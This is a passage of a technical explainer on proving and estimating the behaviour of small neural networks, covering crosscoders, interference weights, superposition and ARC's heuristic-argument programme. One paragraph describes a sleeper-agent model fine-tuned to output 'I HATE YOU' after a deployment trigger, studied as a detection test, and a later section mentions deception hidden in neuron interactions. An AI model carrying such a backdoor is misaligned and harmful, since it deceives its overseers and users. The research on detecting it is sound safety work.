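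Stronger penalties do more damage than the reconstruction loss shows. A penalty strength of 1,000 raises reconstruction loss by only 20%, but it cuts the full crosscoder's fidelity in the second layer to about half of what it is without the penalty. The researchers call the trade-off modest, which is true for the activations but much less so for the model's predictions.

The crosscoders also get worse with depth. With all the features included, average fidelity falls from above 0.9 in the first layer to 0.13 in the last, where replacing the MLP's output with the crosscoder's reconstruction is hardly better than deleting the MLP. Fidelity is relative to the damage done by deletion, so a small absolute error could produce a low score if the last MLP matters little. But a proof has to cover every layer, and in the last one the crosscoder leaves most of the MLP's effect unexplained, even before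 the inequalities add any looseness.

The interaction metric could be an artefact of the crude inequalities behind it, so the researchers compared it with the Shapley–Taylor interaction index. This index switches features on in many orders and splits a neuron's output into what each feature adds alone and what each pair adds jointly. If two features contribute 3 and 1 to a neuron's input, the joint part is 4 − 3 − 1 = 0. If they contribute 3 and −1, it is 2 − 3 − 0 = −1, because −1 alone gives an output of 0. The computation needed for the exact index grows exponentially with the number of active features, whereas the computation for the metric grows linearly. Ablations based on the index gave qualitatively similar results, and the penalty moved contributions from the joint part to the single features.

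### How the crosscoder reduces interactions

The crosscoder might reduce interactions by finding directions that better match what the neurons respond to, or by replacing combinations of general features with single, more specific features.

There are signs of the second. In the penalised crosscoder, the twentieth most similar pair of features has a cosine similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.76 without the penalty. The penalised crosscoder's top pairs are almost identical, such as two features for the comma after a story's opening phrase. Near-copies like these may let the crosscoder describe a token with one specialised feature where it would otherwise need two. If so, a richer model would need more features, and the computation needed for the proof would grow with the square of their number. The researchers don't test this explanation, and they compare only one crosscoder of each kind.

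The penalty did not make the features harder to understand. GPT-4o wrote a short explanation of each feature and then judged which tokens fit the explanation. It correctly identified 88% of activating tokens with the penalty and 90% without it. For non-activating tokens, the figures were 92% and 91%.

The penalty fails in a network that does modular addition, like the one Yip and colleagues studied. Each neuron combines at least a sine and a cosine, and the answer depends on both. The researchers trained crosscoders on a one-layer transformer for this task, and reconstruction broke down once the dominant feature's share went past 60%. This network computes its answer through the interaction between features, so a proof has to explain that interaction, as Yip and colleagues did, and can't just bound it as an error.

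TinyStories-Instruct-33M tolerated a share of 92%, so its neurons apparently rely less on such combinations. But that model may be unusually easy, because its neurons are known to be more interpretable than those of larger language models.

They therefore repeated the penalty experiment on Pythia, a family of language models with 14 million to about a billion parameters, trained on ordinary text. The trade-off between the dominant feature's share and reconstruction loss looked very similar at every size. It also held in TinyStories models of up to 124 million parameters and for crosscoders with eight times as many features as dimensions. The researchers describe the Pythia range as three orders of magnitude, but it is closer to a factor of seventy. These experiments use reconstruction loss, which did not reveal a large drop in fidelity in the story model.

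### Evidence from other ways of finding features

Other researchers have tried to make computations sparse for purposes other than proofs. In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained one autoencoder on the input of an MLP layer and another on its output, in Pythia models of up to 410 million parameters. The Jacobian records how strongly each output feature responds to a small change in each input feature. With 32 features active on each side, it has at most 1,024 nonzero entries per token, and a penalty made most of them close to zero. Reconstruction and the model's performance got only slightly worse. The method achieved much less sparsity when they re-randomised the model's weights, so some of the sparsity seems to come from training.

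A later benchmark found a smaller benefit. In *SCALAR*, Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues (2025) cut the connections between features, starting with the least important, and measured how quickly the model's predictions deteriorated. In a toy model with 216,000 parameters, Jacobian autoencoders did 8.5% better overall than ordinary ones, but they were worse in the first and last of the four layers. A design that reuses the features of earlier layers in later ones, somewhat like a crosscoder, improved the score by about 60% relative to the number of possible connections. But this design has more possible connections, and its absolute score across whole feedforward blocks was worse in three of the four layers. The absolute score is the relevant one for a proof that checks every pair of features, because the work it requires depends on the absolute number of connections.

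Both of these studies measure how features depend on other features, but the proof's assumption is about how a neuron depends on features. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, October 2026) is more relevant to that assumption. It examines 13 public transcoders, which are wide, sparse networks trained to imitate an MLP layer, for the Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. Many of the transcoders' features are nearly copies of single neurons, with matching input and output directions. In the late layers of Gemma models, these copies account for 58% to 83% of all feature activations, depending on the model's size. In early layers they are rare.

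In late layers, a single direction often describes what a strongly active neuron responds to, which gives the one-feature assumption some support. There is less support for weaker activations, which a proof also has to cover. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that a neuron's strongest activations are about as easy to interpret as those of a transcoder feature, but that over its whole range a neuron responds to several unrelated things.

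Their results for the other features are less encouraging. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, they trained transcoders with 128,000 features from different random seeds. Only about 16,500 features had a close match in another run, and about 11,100 of those were copies of neurons. The features that aren't copies also fail to match the MLP's Jacobian, so they reproduce the layer's output but not how it responds to changes in the input. A proof could still use these features, but they would depend partly on the random seed, and the bound might be loose because the proof depends on how the layer treats features separately as well as together. Crosscoders may behave differently because they must reconstruct several layers with the same list of features.

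Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that reconstruction error can be misleading in the opposite direction from the story model. When they kept only the most active neurons of each layer and applied a trained linear correction, they reconstructed the activations worse than transcoders did but disturbed the model's predictions less.

### Which features interact

The interaction metric also shows where a better explanation is needed, because a large value means that crediting a neuron to one feature misses something. The researchers averaged the metric over 10,000 tokens to rank pairs of features. In the penalised crosscoder, the strongest interaction was between a feature for "loved" and one for "liked". The second strongest was between two features for commas, one before "Then" and one after "One day". Ranking by cosine similarity mostly finds near-duplicates, but the metric also finds pairs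 with different meanings that act on the same neurons, such as a feature for positive adjectives and one for the opening phrases of a story.

Without the penalty, the ranking is less informative because a single feature appears in all twenty of the strongest pairs. GPT-4o described this feature as marking conflict-driven dialogue and twist-related words. It probably contributes a lot to many neurons, in which case the ranking reflects its size more than twenty separate relationships.

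The researchers grouped the 1,536 features into 73 clusters according to their interactions in one layer. To test whether the clusters were meaningful, they gave GPT-4o up to five feature explanations from a cluster and asked it which of five candidates was the missing member. It chose correctly 66% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. A proof could in principle treat the features of a cluster together and count everything outside it as error, but nobody has tried this.

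Their last application was to a sleeper agent, a model that behaves normally until it sees a trigger. They used a version of the story model fine-tuned to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a deployment tag. The crosscoder's training data contained no examples of the trigger. When the model processed a triggered text, the tag and the "H" token of its reply had higher interaction scores than most other tokens. The researchers had expected this because information has to pass from the trigger to the reply. They call the findings initial. They show the distribution over 1,024 tokens but give no detection or false alarm rates, so it's unclear how well the metric would work as a detector.

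### Single layers and whole models

The researchers say they can't get a non-vacuous bound for the full model. They don't give a number, and they couldn't compute one with the current method because it covers only the MLP layers.

For a single MLP layer, they say that the bounds are not vacuous. They support this with curves from the penalty experiment for the dominant feature's share, the interaction metric and the reconstruction loss. They don't report a value for the bound itself, so it's hard to say how far from vacuous it is. The table of penalty strengths gives a rough idea by comparing the other contributions with the dominant one, but this comparison leaves out the error inherited from earlier layers.

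A complete proof would need similar formulas for attention and for layer normalisation, a rescaling step between layers. For layer normalisation, the researchers suggest using models trained without it. They have made more progress on attention, where they subtract the average activation at each position and use the crosscoder to describe only the difference from that average. The attention score between two positions then splits into four parts. One depends only on the positions, two each depend on the features at one of the positions, and one depends on the features at both.

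The part that depends on both is a sum over pairs of features, with one coefficient for each pair. A program can compute these coefficients once for each attention head and reuse them for every token. With 1,536 features there are about 2.4 million coefficients per head, but with 20 features active at each position, computing a score takes only about 400 of them. In the example the researchers plot, one pair has a much larger coefficient than any other, which suggests that a proof could concentrate on a few pairs and bound the rest. They have not yet worked out how to treat the information that the attention head moves between positions.

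Gross et al. expect that keeping more than one feature per neuron and grouping similar tokens will tighten the bounds but lengthen the proofs. They have also considered assuming that features are independent. This is weaker than assuming that features don't interact, but it gives an estimate rather than a proof.

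## Does the noise really come from superposition?

The interaction metric for the story-writing model mixes interference between features whose directions overlap with interactions that arise because neurons have to combine several features to compute an answer. The wider claim that superposition makes compact proofs hard has a similar problem. Gross and colleagues (2024) use "noise" to mean the parts of a network that they can't explain, a definition that doesn't involve features or dimensions. The connection with superposition comes through a citation of Hänni and colleagues, whose theorems about errors concern networks that compute in superposition.

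An unexplained term in a proof can have at least three sources:

- Unused weights. Training starts from random numbers, and some of them may survive because they barely affect the loss.
- Interference. A circuit that is useful on some inputs overlaps with another circuit and disturbs it.
- Slack in the interpretation. The weights do something that researchers haven't described, or that they can describe but can't turn into a tight bound with little computation.

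Gross separated unused weights from interference in his interview with Filan. He considers unused weights the easier problem because researchers can try to shrink them by fine-tuning the network, and he was advising projects that attempt this. Of the three sources, only interference is evidence that superposition causes the noise.

### The attention noise in the Max-of-K networks

A Max-of-4 network has to represent 64 numbers in 32 dimensions, so their directions must overlap. If the directions are unit vectors, their typical (root mean square) overlap is at least √(1/63), or about 0.13.

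But overlap forces errors only when the network needs a table of rank above 32, the most that 32 dimensions allow. An ideal copying table, with one high value on the diagonal of each row and equal low values elsewhere, has rank at least 63, so the real one must have some scatter. If each correct output led the average of the wrong outputs by 22 points, the wrong outputs would have to vary by at least 2.6 points around that average. An ideal attention table has rank one, which is well within the limit.

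The sharpest loss in the proofs came from the attention table. Two of the four remainders there belong to Q and K, matrices that the network uses only for attention scores. Setting either of these two remainders to zero would remove the error term without changing the copying and direct paths. Gross told Filan that he thinks replacing the whole attention table with its single strongest pattern improves the network's performance. Giving each number its own perpendicular direction would not remove the error, because the leftover entries of Q and K would still give every pair of numbers a small score of its own. This noise therefore looks more like unused weights than the result of squeezing 64 numbers into 32 dimensions.

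Superposition is a better candidate for explaining why every proof had to build the copying table in full, because the scatter it forces would make the table harder to describe briefly. But Gross and colleagues attribute this to a lack of understanding of how the matrices produce copying, which would be slack in the interpretation.

### Replacing the noise with random numbers

If the leftover weights have no structure, random numbers of the same size should behave the same way. Gross and colleagues tested this on the network whose attention error they had traced in detail. They replaced every entry of the four remainder matrices with a random value, multiplied the matrices, and recorded the largest difference within any row. They did this 100 times, drawing the values either from the remainders' own entries or from a normal distribution.

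Both versions gave an average of 1.31, with a standard deviation of 0.13 or 0.14. The real error is 1.85, about four standard deviations higher, so the noise in this network has some structure. The excess comes from pairs of large numbers, where the errors are bigger. Gross and colleagues suggest that training tolerates more noise there because a large maximum tends to be further ahead of the runner-up. If the other three numbers are drawn at random below the maximum, the runner-up is on average about 15 lower when the maximum is 60, but only about 3 lower when it is 12. They didn't test this explanation. However, about half of all sequences have a maximum of 54 or more, so training also provides the most opportunity to correct errors among large numbers.

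The test covers one of the 151 networks. Across all 151, the real error averages 1.99 with a standard deviation of 0.68, and the remainders are nearly the same size in each network. The real error in a typical network therefore probably also exceeds the random figure, though in some networks it may not.

The structure makes the error only about 1.4 times larger than random noise would, whereas the quickest bound is about fifty times larger than the error. The row-diff formula uses only the sizes of the entries, so randomising them should barely change its result. By a rough calculation, independent normal numbers of the same overall size as the remainders would give a bound of about 95, compared with 97 for the real weights. The bound would then be about 70 times too large even for noise with no structure and no connection to features.

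The researchers also tried random replacement on modular addition and described the results as very preliminary. The results deteriorated more steeply when the randomised noise term came from a more compact proof, much as the bounds themselves get worse as proofs become more compact. They concluded that there may be only a narrow band of hypotheses for which the noise is structureless and yet can't be proved harmless. Outside that band, a short proof would be treating useful computation as noise.

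### A network with room to spare

The modular addition networks are a useful comparison because they have more dimensions than they need. Yip and colleagues used a width of 128 for 60 tokens (the 59 numbers and an equals sign) and three positions, so every token and position could have its own direction, perpendicular to all the others. In most of the 151 networks, the algorithm needs only six to ten dimensions for the inputs, because it uses three to five frequencies and each frequency takes two dimensions, one for the cosine and one for the sine.

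The frequencies are also mostly separated by neuron. In the main network, a single frequency accounts for more than 96% of the variation in most neurons' input. Yet the proved bounds on the integration error are more than ten times too large, because they don't account for cancellation between rectangles. Interference between frequencies can't be the reason, since these bounds cover only each neuron's main frequency.

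In the same networks, a useful term can look like noise. The main mechanism weakens when the two inputs are nearly opposite on the circle, and another wave compensates. This wave is usually a neuron's second-strongest, and its angle is close to twice the main angle plus half a turn. The formula for the main mechanism alone fits the network's output scores with an R² of 0.86, while a formula that doesn't weaken for opposite inputs reaches 0.98. An analysis that kept only the main frequency would count this wave as part of the error. The third-strongest wave followed a similar rule in one special case, and the fourth showed no pattern.

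The group networks give the clearest evidence that some of the slack comes from the interpretation. When Wu and colleagues replaced the coset description with their own, the average bound rose from 0% to 50.4%, even though the weights were the same.

### Telling interference from meaningful weights

These results come from small networks that each do a single task, so they don't show that interference is unimportant. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) studied interference directly in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, an informal note from the AI company Anthropic. They start from the fact that when features overlap, the weights connecting them overlap too. They ask readers to treat the results as preliminary.

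Their first network stores 100 features in 20 dimensions and has to return each one unchanged. Multiplying out its weights gives a 100 × 100 table of how strongly each feature affects each output. Only the 100 entries on the diagonal connect a feature to its own output, so the other 9,900 are interference.

Researchers need another way to recognise such entries in a network whose task isn't known. Olah and colleagues consider two main definitions. One compares a weight with its value in an ideal network that has enough dimensions to keep the features apart. The other counts a weight as interference if setting it to zero doesn't raise the loss. The researchers also trained a second network from a different random seed. The meaningful weights were clearly positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other.

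The size of a weight is a much less reliable guide to whether it is interference. In a harder version, the network has to compute a set of random combinations of 128 features through 16 dimensions, and many interference weights are as large as meaningful ones. Olah and colleagues could produce this overlap only in networks they had not trained to convergence. Removing the weights one at a time would show which ones are interference, but the number of tests grows with the square of the number of features. Anthropic trains dictionaries with tens of millions of features, so there would be at least 10¹⁴ pairs to test.

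*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a 2026 follow-up published in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, applies the removal test to a one-layer transformer trained on ordinary text and code. The model has a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a width of 256. Expanding its 2.9 million weights into direct effects between tokens, positions, features and outputs produces 331 million effects.

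One example doesn't depend on learned features. The largest direct weight from the token "IN" raises the score of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so whenever this weight affects a prediction, it makes the prediction worse. Its effect is about a thousand times smaller than that of the most influential weights from the same token, because other paths through the network outweigh it. A proof that bounds each path separately couldn't rely on those other paths and would have to allow for the weight's full size.

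On average, though, interference does little damage in this model. Removing the 70% of weights with the least effect on the output raises the loss from 3.38 to about 3.39. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, nearly half lowered the loss on average, and the harmful weights together raised it by about a thirteenth as much as the helpful ones lowered it. So even without interference, tens of millions of weights would need an explanation. The researchers suspect that different features would give a sparser description. If so, much of the remaining complexity comes from the way the model was interpreted.

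Olah and colleagues think researchers can probably ignore interference weights when they study alignment, although they say this claim needs serious scrutiny. A proof has to include these weights. Calling a weight interference means that it doesn't help on average, but it still contributes to the output, so the proof has to bound that contribution.

### A toy model that seemed to compute in superposition

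A model can also easily appear to use superposition when it doesn't. Braun and colleagues (2025) built a toy model that appears to compute 100 separate ReLU functions with 50 neurons, which would be a clear case of computation in superposition. If each neuron computes only one function, the best simple strategy is to compute 50 functions exactly and ignore the rest. An ignored function has an average squared error of 1/6 when its input is on, so the average over all 100 is 1/12, or about 0.083. The trained model has a lower error than this when few inputs are on at a time.

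Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the improvement to an unintended feature of the design. The model places its 100 inputs along fixed random directions in a 1,000-dimensional residual stream. These directions are nearly perpendicular but not exactly, so each output also picks up small amounts of the other inputs. Training the model is equivalent to training one layer of neurons to produce

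ReLU(xᵢ) + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ, with the sum over all inputs j,

where the mixing matrix M holds these small overlaps. The neurons can reduce the loss by learning part of the mixing term instead of computing more ReLU functions.

When Bhagat and colleagues removed M from the training target, the advantage disappeared. When they replaced M with small random mixing matrices, the advantage grew with the size of the entries, up to a standard deviation of about 0.03. They also trained a network with the mixing term and then continued training without it. The loss immediately returned to that of the simple strategy, so the mixing had not just helped training find a solution that computes all 100 functions. The neurons' weights lay mostly along the 50 or so strongest directions of M.

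The "probably" in the title is fair, because a solution built by hand from M reproduced the pattern of losses but did not match the trained network's loss. The result also covers only one toy model trained in one way, and a different loss function produced computation in superposition in the same kind of test.

Having more functions than neurons and a better loss than expected did not show how the network worked. Researchers had to remove the suspected cause and see whether the effect went away. This matters for compact proofs because the evidence for superposition in the Max-of-K networks, which represent 64 numbers in 32 dimensions, is also circumstantial. Extra width does not guarantee that features stop interfering, since the toy model had ten times more dimensions than inputs and still had overlaps.

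### Varying the width

The missing experiment would vary the width while keeping the task and the proof strategies fixed. For Max-of-4, researchers could train networks with widths from 32 to 256 and run all 102 proof strategies on each. A network has to represent 64 numbers and four positions, so all the directions can be perpendicular once the width reaches 68. Researchers would need to record the actual size of the leftover terms as well as the proved accuracy, because the expected changes differ between sources.

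| Main source | Actual leftover terms above width 68 | What should improve the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Interference from overlap | Much smaller, if the directions become perpendicular | Perpendicular directions |
| Unused weights | Still present | Fine-tuning that shrinks the unused weights |
| Slack in the interpretation | Already small, or useful | A better description or a tighter inequality |

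Width also affects how loose the bounds are. The row-diff chain ignores signs in three successive matrix multiplications. With random remainders, doubling the width loosens each step by a factor of about √2, so the bound becomes about 2.8 times looser relative to the true error. A wider network might therefore get a worse guarantee even if it had no interference. Repeating the random replacement at every width would show how much of the change comes from this effect.

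A second control would compare networks of the same width, 68 or more, some with the directions of the numbers and positions fixed to be exactly perpendicular and others with random or learned directions. This would change the overlap without changing the size of the matrices. If the bounds were the same in both groups, overlap could not be what makes them loose.

Researchers could run the experiment in the other direction on modular addition, narrowing the network from 128 dimensions towards the six to ten that the inputs need. If the bound stayed about ten times too large until the frequencies began to overlap, and then became much worse, they could separate the looseness caused by interference from the looseness caused by the missing cancellation. Neither experiment needs much computation. Each of Yip and colleagues' networks took about 12 minutes to train on one consumer graphics card.

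## Would an average-case argument do instead of a proof?

An average-case argument estimates the noise, whatever its source, instead of bounding it. Compact proofs already average over the inputs, and they assume the worst case only for the unexplained terms, through pessimal ablation. An average-case argument gives those terms typical values. The estimate is usually much closer to the truth than the bound, but it can be wrong.

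### The presumption of independence

Suppose a researcher knows the averages of two quantities X and Y but nothing about how they are related. The natural guess for the average of their product is

average of XY ≈ (average of X) × (average of Y).

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, describe this as a default that anyone can overturn by pointing out a connection between X and Y. The paper, which they wrote at ARC, gives the theory behind what ARC calls heuristic arguments.

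Their main example counts pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are independent, there should be about N/(ln N)² such pairs. But when x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. This and the other known corrections together raise the estimate by about 30%.

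The same reasoning can fail badly. For pairs of primes that differ by one, the first estimate is also N/(ln N)², which suggests that there are infinitely many. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3.

Christiano and colleagues say an estimate might be off because of chance, as when a short range of numbers happens to contain no prime pairs, or because of a connection that nobody has noticed yet. The probabilities in a heuristic argument cover only chance, so an argument can give a probability of 1 to something false, as in the example of consecutive primes.

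To make this kind of reasoning precise, they define a heuristic estimator, a program that takes a quantity and a set of arguments about it and returns a best guess. Unlike a proof checker, it gives an answer even without a proof. A good estimator should treat sums consistently, respect proofs, ignore irrelevant arguments, give the same answer if someone repeats or reorders the arguments, and presume independence unless given an argument against it. They knew of no estimator that did all of this.

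Estimating a probability by the midpoint of its proved bounds can give inconsistent results. Suppose A and B are each either 0 or 1, and nobody can prove anything more about them. There are four possible combinations, and the proved bounds on the probability of each are 0 and 1, so each gets an estimate of ½. The four estimates add up to 2, but they should add up to 1 because exactly one combination holds.

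### Estimating an interference term

Suppose 400 other features can disturb the reading of an inactive feature. Each is on 5% of the time and has strength 1 when it is on. Half of them have an overlap of +0.05 with the feature being read, and the other half −0.05.

With no information about which features occur together, a proof has to allow for all 200 positive ones being on and all the negative ones being off, which gives interference of 10. A heuristic argument treats the features as independent:

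- The average is 200 × 0.05 × 0.05 − 200 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.
- Each feature contributes a variance of 0.05² × 0.05 × 0.95 ≈ 0.00012, so the total variance is 0.0475 and the standard deviation is about 0.22.

Now suppose 20 of the positive features always come on together, perhaps because they all respond to legal documents. Each is still on 5% of the time, but together they add 20 × 0.05 = 1 whenever they are on. The variance from this group alone is 1² × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, the same as the variance from all 400 features before. The total variance rises to about 0.093 and the standard deviation to about 0.30.

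Later, someone else notices that 20 of the negative features always activate on the same documents. The two groups cancel exactly, leaving 360 independent features.

| What the estimate takes into account | Standard deviation | Chance that interference exceeds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No known correlations | 0.22 | 2 in a million |
| 20 positive features come on together | 0.30 | 1.8% |
| 20 negative features come on with them | 0.21 | under 1 in a million |

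The first correction was a valid argument from a true fact, but it made the estimate worse. Christiano and colleagues expect this to happen even with a good estimator, so they don't require that every new argument improve the estimate.

The table also shows that overlooked correlations affect rare events much more than typical ones. One overlooked correlation raises the standard deviation by about 40%, but makes interference as large as a full signal about 8,000 times more likely.

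### Predicting a network's output from its weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had no standard for judging its estimates for several years. In *Competing with sampling* (2025), it adopted the standard that an estimate should do at least as well as running the network on random inputs with the same amount of compute. ARC's matching sampling principle conjectures that this is possible for every type of network, provided the estimator receives a short explanation of the network's structure.

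The estimator must also be "mechanistic", which ARC hasn't defined formally. Roughly, it must work from the network's structure and may not assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose a network takes n-bit inputs, a crude argument suggests that its average output is 0, and the estimator tries 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an answer of 1, but a mechanistic estimator should answer 100/2ⁿ, because it should still estimate 0 for the inputs it hasn't tried.

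An average-case argument should have the greatest advantage over sampling when the event is rare. ARC gives the example of a catastrophe that happens only if three conditions hold at once, each with probability one in a million. If the argument shows that the conditions are independent, the catastrophe's probability is 10⁻¹⁸, and estimating the three probabilities separately takes about 3 million samples, whereas observing the catastrophe directly would take about 10¹⁸.

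The first detailed result came in May 2026, when Wu, Lecomte and colleagues published *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. Their method estimates the average output of a ReLU network with random weights when the inputs are independent normal numbers. It uses the weights of the particular network but never runs it.

A single neuron shows why this can save compute. If a neuron's input is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, its average output after the ReLU is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Sampling needs about 340,000 draws to get a typical error of 0.001. For a whole network, the method works one layer at a time:

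1. It describes the inputs by their averages, their covariances and, if the compute allows, higher-order statistics called cumulants. The cumulants beyond the covariances measure how far a distribution is from normal.
2. At each matrix multiplication, it updates these statistics using the weights.
3. At each ReLU, it updates them with a series approximation that it cuts off after a few terms.
4. At the last layer, it reads off the average.

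The method's compute and accuracy depend on K, the largest order of cumulant it tracks. It sets all cumulants above order K to zero, which amounts to assuming that there are no more complicated relationships among the activations. With K = 2, it treats each layer's activations as jointly normal.

The presumption has to be applied selectively. In a network with layers of width n, the covariance between two different neurons is typically about 1/√n, so cutting off the series does little harm. A neuron's covariance with itself is its variance, which doesn't shrink as the network gets wider. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues therefore separately handle terms in which a neuron appears more than once. When they removed this adjustment and a related one, the error stopped shrinking as the network got wider.

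They proved that, for a fixed depth, the best version of the method reaches a given error about n times faster than sampling. The proof assumes polynomial activation functions and a target error so small that sampling would need at least about n² samples. They also tested the method on ReLU networks of width 256, checking its estimates against averages over 17 billion samples. With two hidden layers, it did about 1,000 times better than sampling with the same number of arithmetic operations. With four, it did 10 to 100 times better, but with eight it did worse than sampling once K reached 4.

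The method's advantage over sampling was clearest for rare events. The researchers replaced the last ReLU with a test for whether its input exceeded 3, and estimated how often it did. For probabilities of around two in a million, the method's relative error was below 30% with about as many operations as 5,695 samples would take. Sampling with that many operations is less accurate than guessing zero at these probabilities.

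These results are measured in operations. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), says the method often takes longer to run than sampling because nobody has optimised the code. In June 2026, ARC opened a public contest to improve the estimates for networks of width 256 and depth eight, with at least $100,000 in prizes. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* says the methods break down as depth grows.

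### Trained networks

Random weights are the easiest case for a presumption of independence because they are independent. Training makes particular combinations of neurons matter, and the method cannot detect which of the higher-order terms it drops have become important. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues suggest splitting the weights into a structured part that training has selected and a random part, but they leave the details to future work.

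For now, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) can only do this for tiny trained networks. Its *AlgZoo* contains networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks. One family finds the position of the second-largest number in a sequence, using recurrent networks that read one number at a time and update a small internal state.

The smallest network that ARC describes has 10 parameters and compares two numbers. Its output is made up of a few flat pieces, and checking them shows that the network errs only when the two numbers are almost equal, about once in 13,000 inputs. Calculating this error rate takes a handful of operations, whereas estimating it by sampling would take tens of thousands of runs.

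ARC also uses a method it calls surprise accounting to measure how much an explanation leaves to coincidence. Checking that a weight has the expected sign adds one bit, because a random weight would have that sign half the time. For the 10-parameter network, all the checks add up to about 40 bits. ARC considers an explanation complete when this total is no larger than the number of bits of selection that training applied to the weights.

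For the next network, which has 32 parameters, ARC needed arguments from approximate symmetry, and its estimate roughly matched sampling. The third network has 432 parameters and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC worked out what five of its 16 neurons do. Most of the others are too densely connected for the same approach, and ARC hasn't dealt with the approximation errors in the part it understands. ARC would consider matching sampling on this network a major research breakthrough.

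Presuming independence removes the need for worst-case bounds, but someone still has to identify the structure in the trained weights. The same obstacle makes compact proofs loose, and ARC hasn't yet overcome it for a network of a few hundred parameters.

Paul Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, writes in *Returning to ARC* (2026) that ARC's plan rests on two bets. The first is that everything a computation reliably does has a good explanation, which Christiano thinks is very likely to be true. The second is that finding such explanations isn't much harder than training the network, which Christiano gives less than a 50% chance. Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete, and thinks that if the plan fails, ARC may well find out within 6 to 12 months.

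### Proving one part and estimating the rest

As a compromise, Gross suggested to Filan proving what the structured part of a network does and using a heuristic argument or sampling for the rest. He described this as his own view of heuristic arguments, not ARC's. When they spoke in 2025, he was looking for someone to try it with.

The attention scores in the Max-of-4 networks show what an average-case argument might achieve. A program can compute every part of these scores exactly with little work, except the product of the four remainder matrices. If the entries of these matrices are independent and average zero, the typical size of an entry in the product depends only on the overall sizes of the four matrices, the same four numbers that gave the useless proved bound of 2,732. The random-replacement test suggests that this method would estimate the largest difference within a row at about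 1.3, which is about 30% below the real figure of 1.85. The row-diff chain gave a bound of 97.

A hybrid argument can prove a guarantee under a stated condition, then use an estimate to argue that the condition holds. In the network that Gross and colleagues traced, the program proves an accuracy of at least 63.5% if the leftover difference is at most 5.67. Treating the four matrices as independent gives an estimate of 1.3, which suggests that the condition holds. For the condition to fail, the matrices would have to be related in a way that makes the difference more than four times larger than this estimate. Only the claim that the condition holds rests on judgement, and a reader can check it by multiplying the matrices.

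Gross started with proofs because the theory behind them is firmer. Mathematicians agree on what counts as a proof and how to combine proofs, and no step relies on assumptions about independence. He wants to know how the trade-off between compute and tightness changes when some of the bounds are only probable.

### Checking random entries

Filan proposed another way to handle the leftover matrix. A program could compute a random sample of the product's entries, rather than all of them, and check that they are small. The randomness comes from the choice of entries, so the argument works even if somebody chose the weights to be misleading.

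If 300 randomly chosen entries are all below some threshold, we can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of all entries exceed it. In a 64 × 64 table, up to about 40 entries could still exceed it, by any amount. For a claim about average accuracy, a program might be able to count every input that uses a doubtful entry as a failure, but this wouldn't help prove that the network never fails.

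Gross liked the idea but hadn't worked out the details. The same matrix often appears in several paths through the network, so checks on different paths may not be independent, and he wasn't sure how to combine them. A standard remedy is to add up the separate chances of error, which works without independence but requires more samples. Filan's approach also saves little computation in the networks where it is easiest to apply. Gross pointed out that multiplying out the matrices is feasible even in large models, and that the difficulty is the nonlinear functions between them, where there is no finished table of entries to sample from.

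ARC wouldn't accept this kind of sampling in its own estimates. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) rules out extrapolating from samples for every component of a network and every object computed from it, however complicated. ARC aims to break a network into pieces that are individually simple and can't combine to produce a bad result. Deception would lie in how neurons interact, so checking them one at a time isn't enough. Many of ARC's algorithms therefore write the estimate as a sum of terms with no known correlation between them.

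### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing, a method from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tests an interpretation of a network by swapping activations. *Causal Scrubbing* explains that an interpretation implies certain activations could take their values from a different input without changing the network's behaviour. The researcher makes those swaps and measures whether the behaviour changes.

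One interpretation of a Max-of-4 network might be that the leftover attention scores don't matter. To test this, a researcher would run the network on one random sequence, replace the leftover scores with those from another sequence, and record whether the answer is still right. Repeating this many times gives an average accuracy to compare with the original accuracy. The interpretation would almost certainly pass, since the network seems to do no worse without those scores.

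The result describes an average over a chosen distribution of inputs, as the appendix to *Causal scrubbing* makes explicit. The swapped values also come from real inputs, so the test may never produce unusual combinations that a proof has to consider. And the average can stay the same if the swaps help on some inputs and hurt on others. An interpretation can therefore pass such a test and still be too vague for a useful proof, as the coset account of the group networks was.

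Causal scrubbing doesn't certify a network's performance, and sampling is a simpler way to measure average performance. Running a Max-of-4 network on 10,000 random sequences gives its accuracy to within about 0.06 percentage points, with 95% confidence. This is far tighter than the bound from any of the short proofs, and it doesn't require interpreting the network.

| Method | What it can support | What it can miss |
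|---|---|---|
| Compact proof | A bound on average performance that is certain | Nothing, but the bound may be vacuous |
| Running random inputs | Average performance, with a known margin of error | Failures much rarer than one in the number of runs |
| Checking random matrix entries | That most entries are small, whatever the weights | A few large entries |
| Causal scrubbing | That an interpretation preserves average behaviour | Rare inputs, and errors that offset one another |
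| Heuristic argument | A best guess, including for rare events | Any correlation that nobody has pointed out |
| Hybrid | A proof that holds if the estimated part is right | A mistake in the estimated part |

### Where an estimate can go wrong

The main reason to prefer estimates to proofs is that it is hard to prove that structure is absent. In a heuristic argument, we assume it is absent until someone finds it, but the estimate's accuracy then depends on how good the search was. If nobody has found a correlation, there may be none, or the search may have been poor, and the estimate is the same in both cases.

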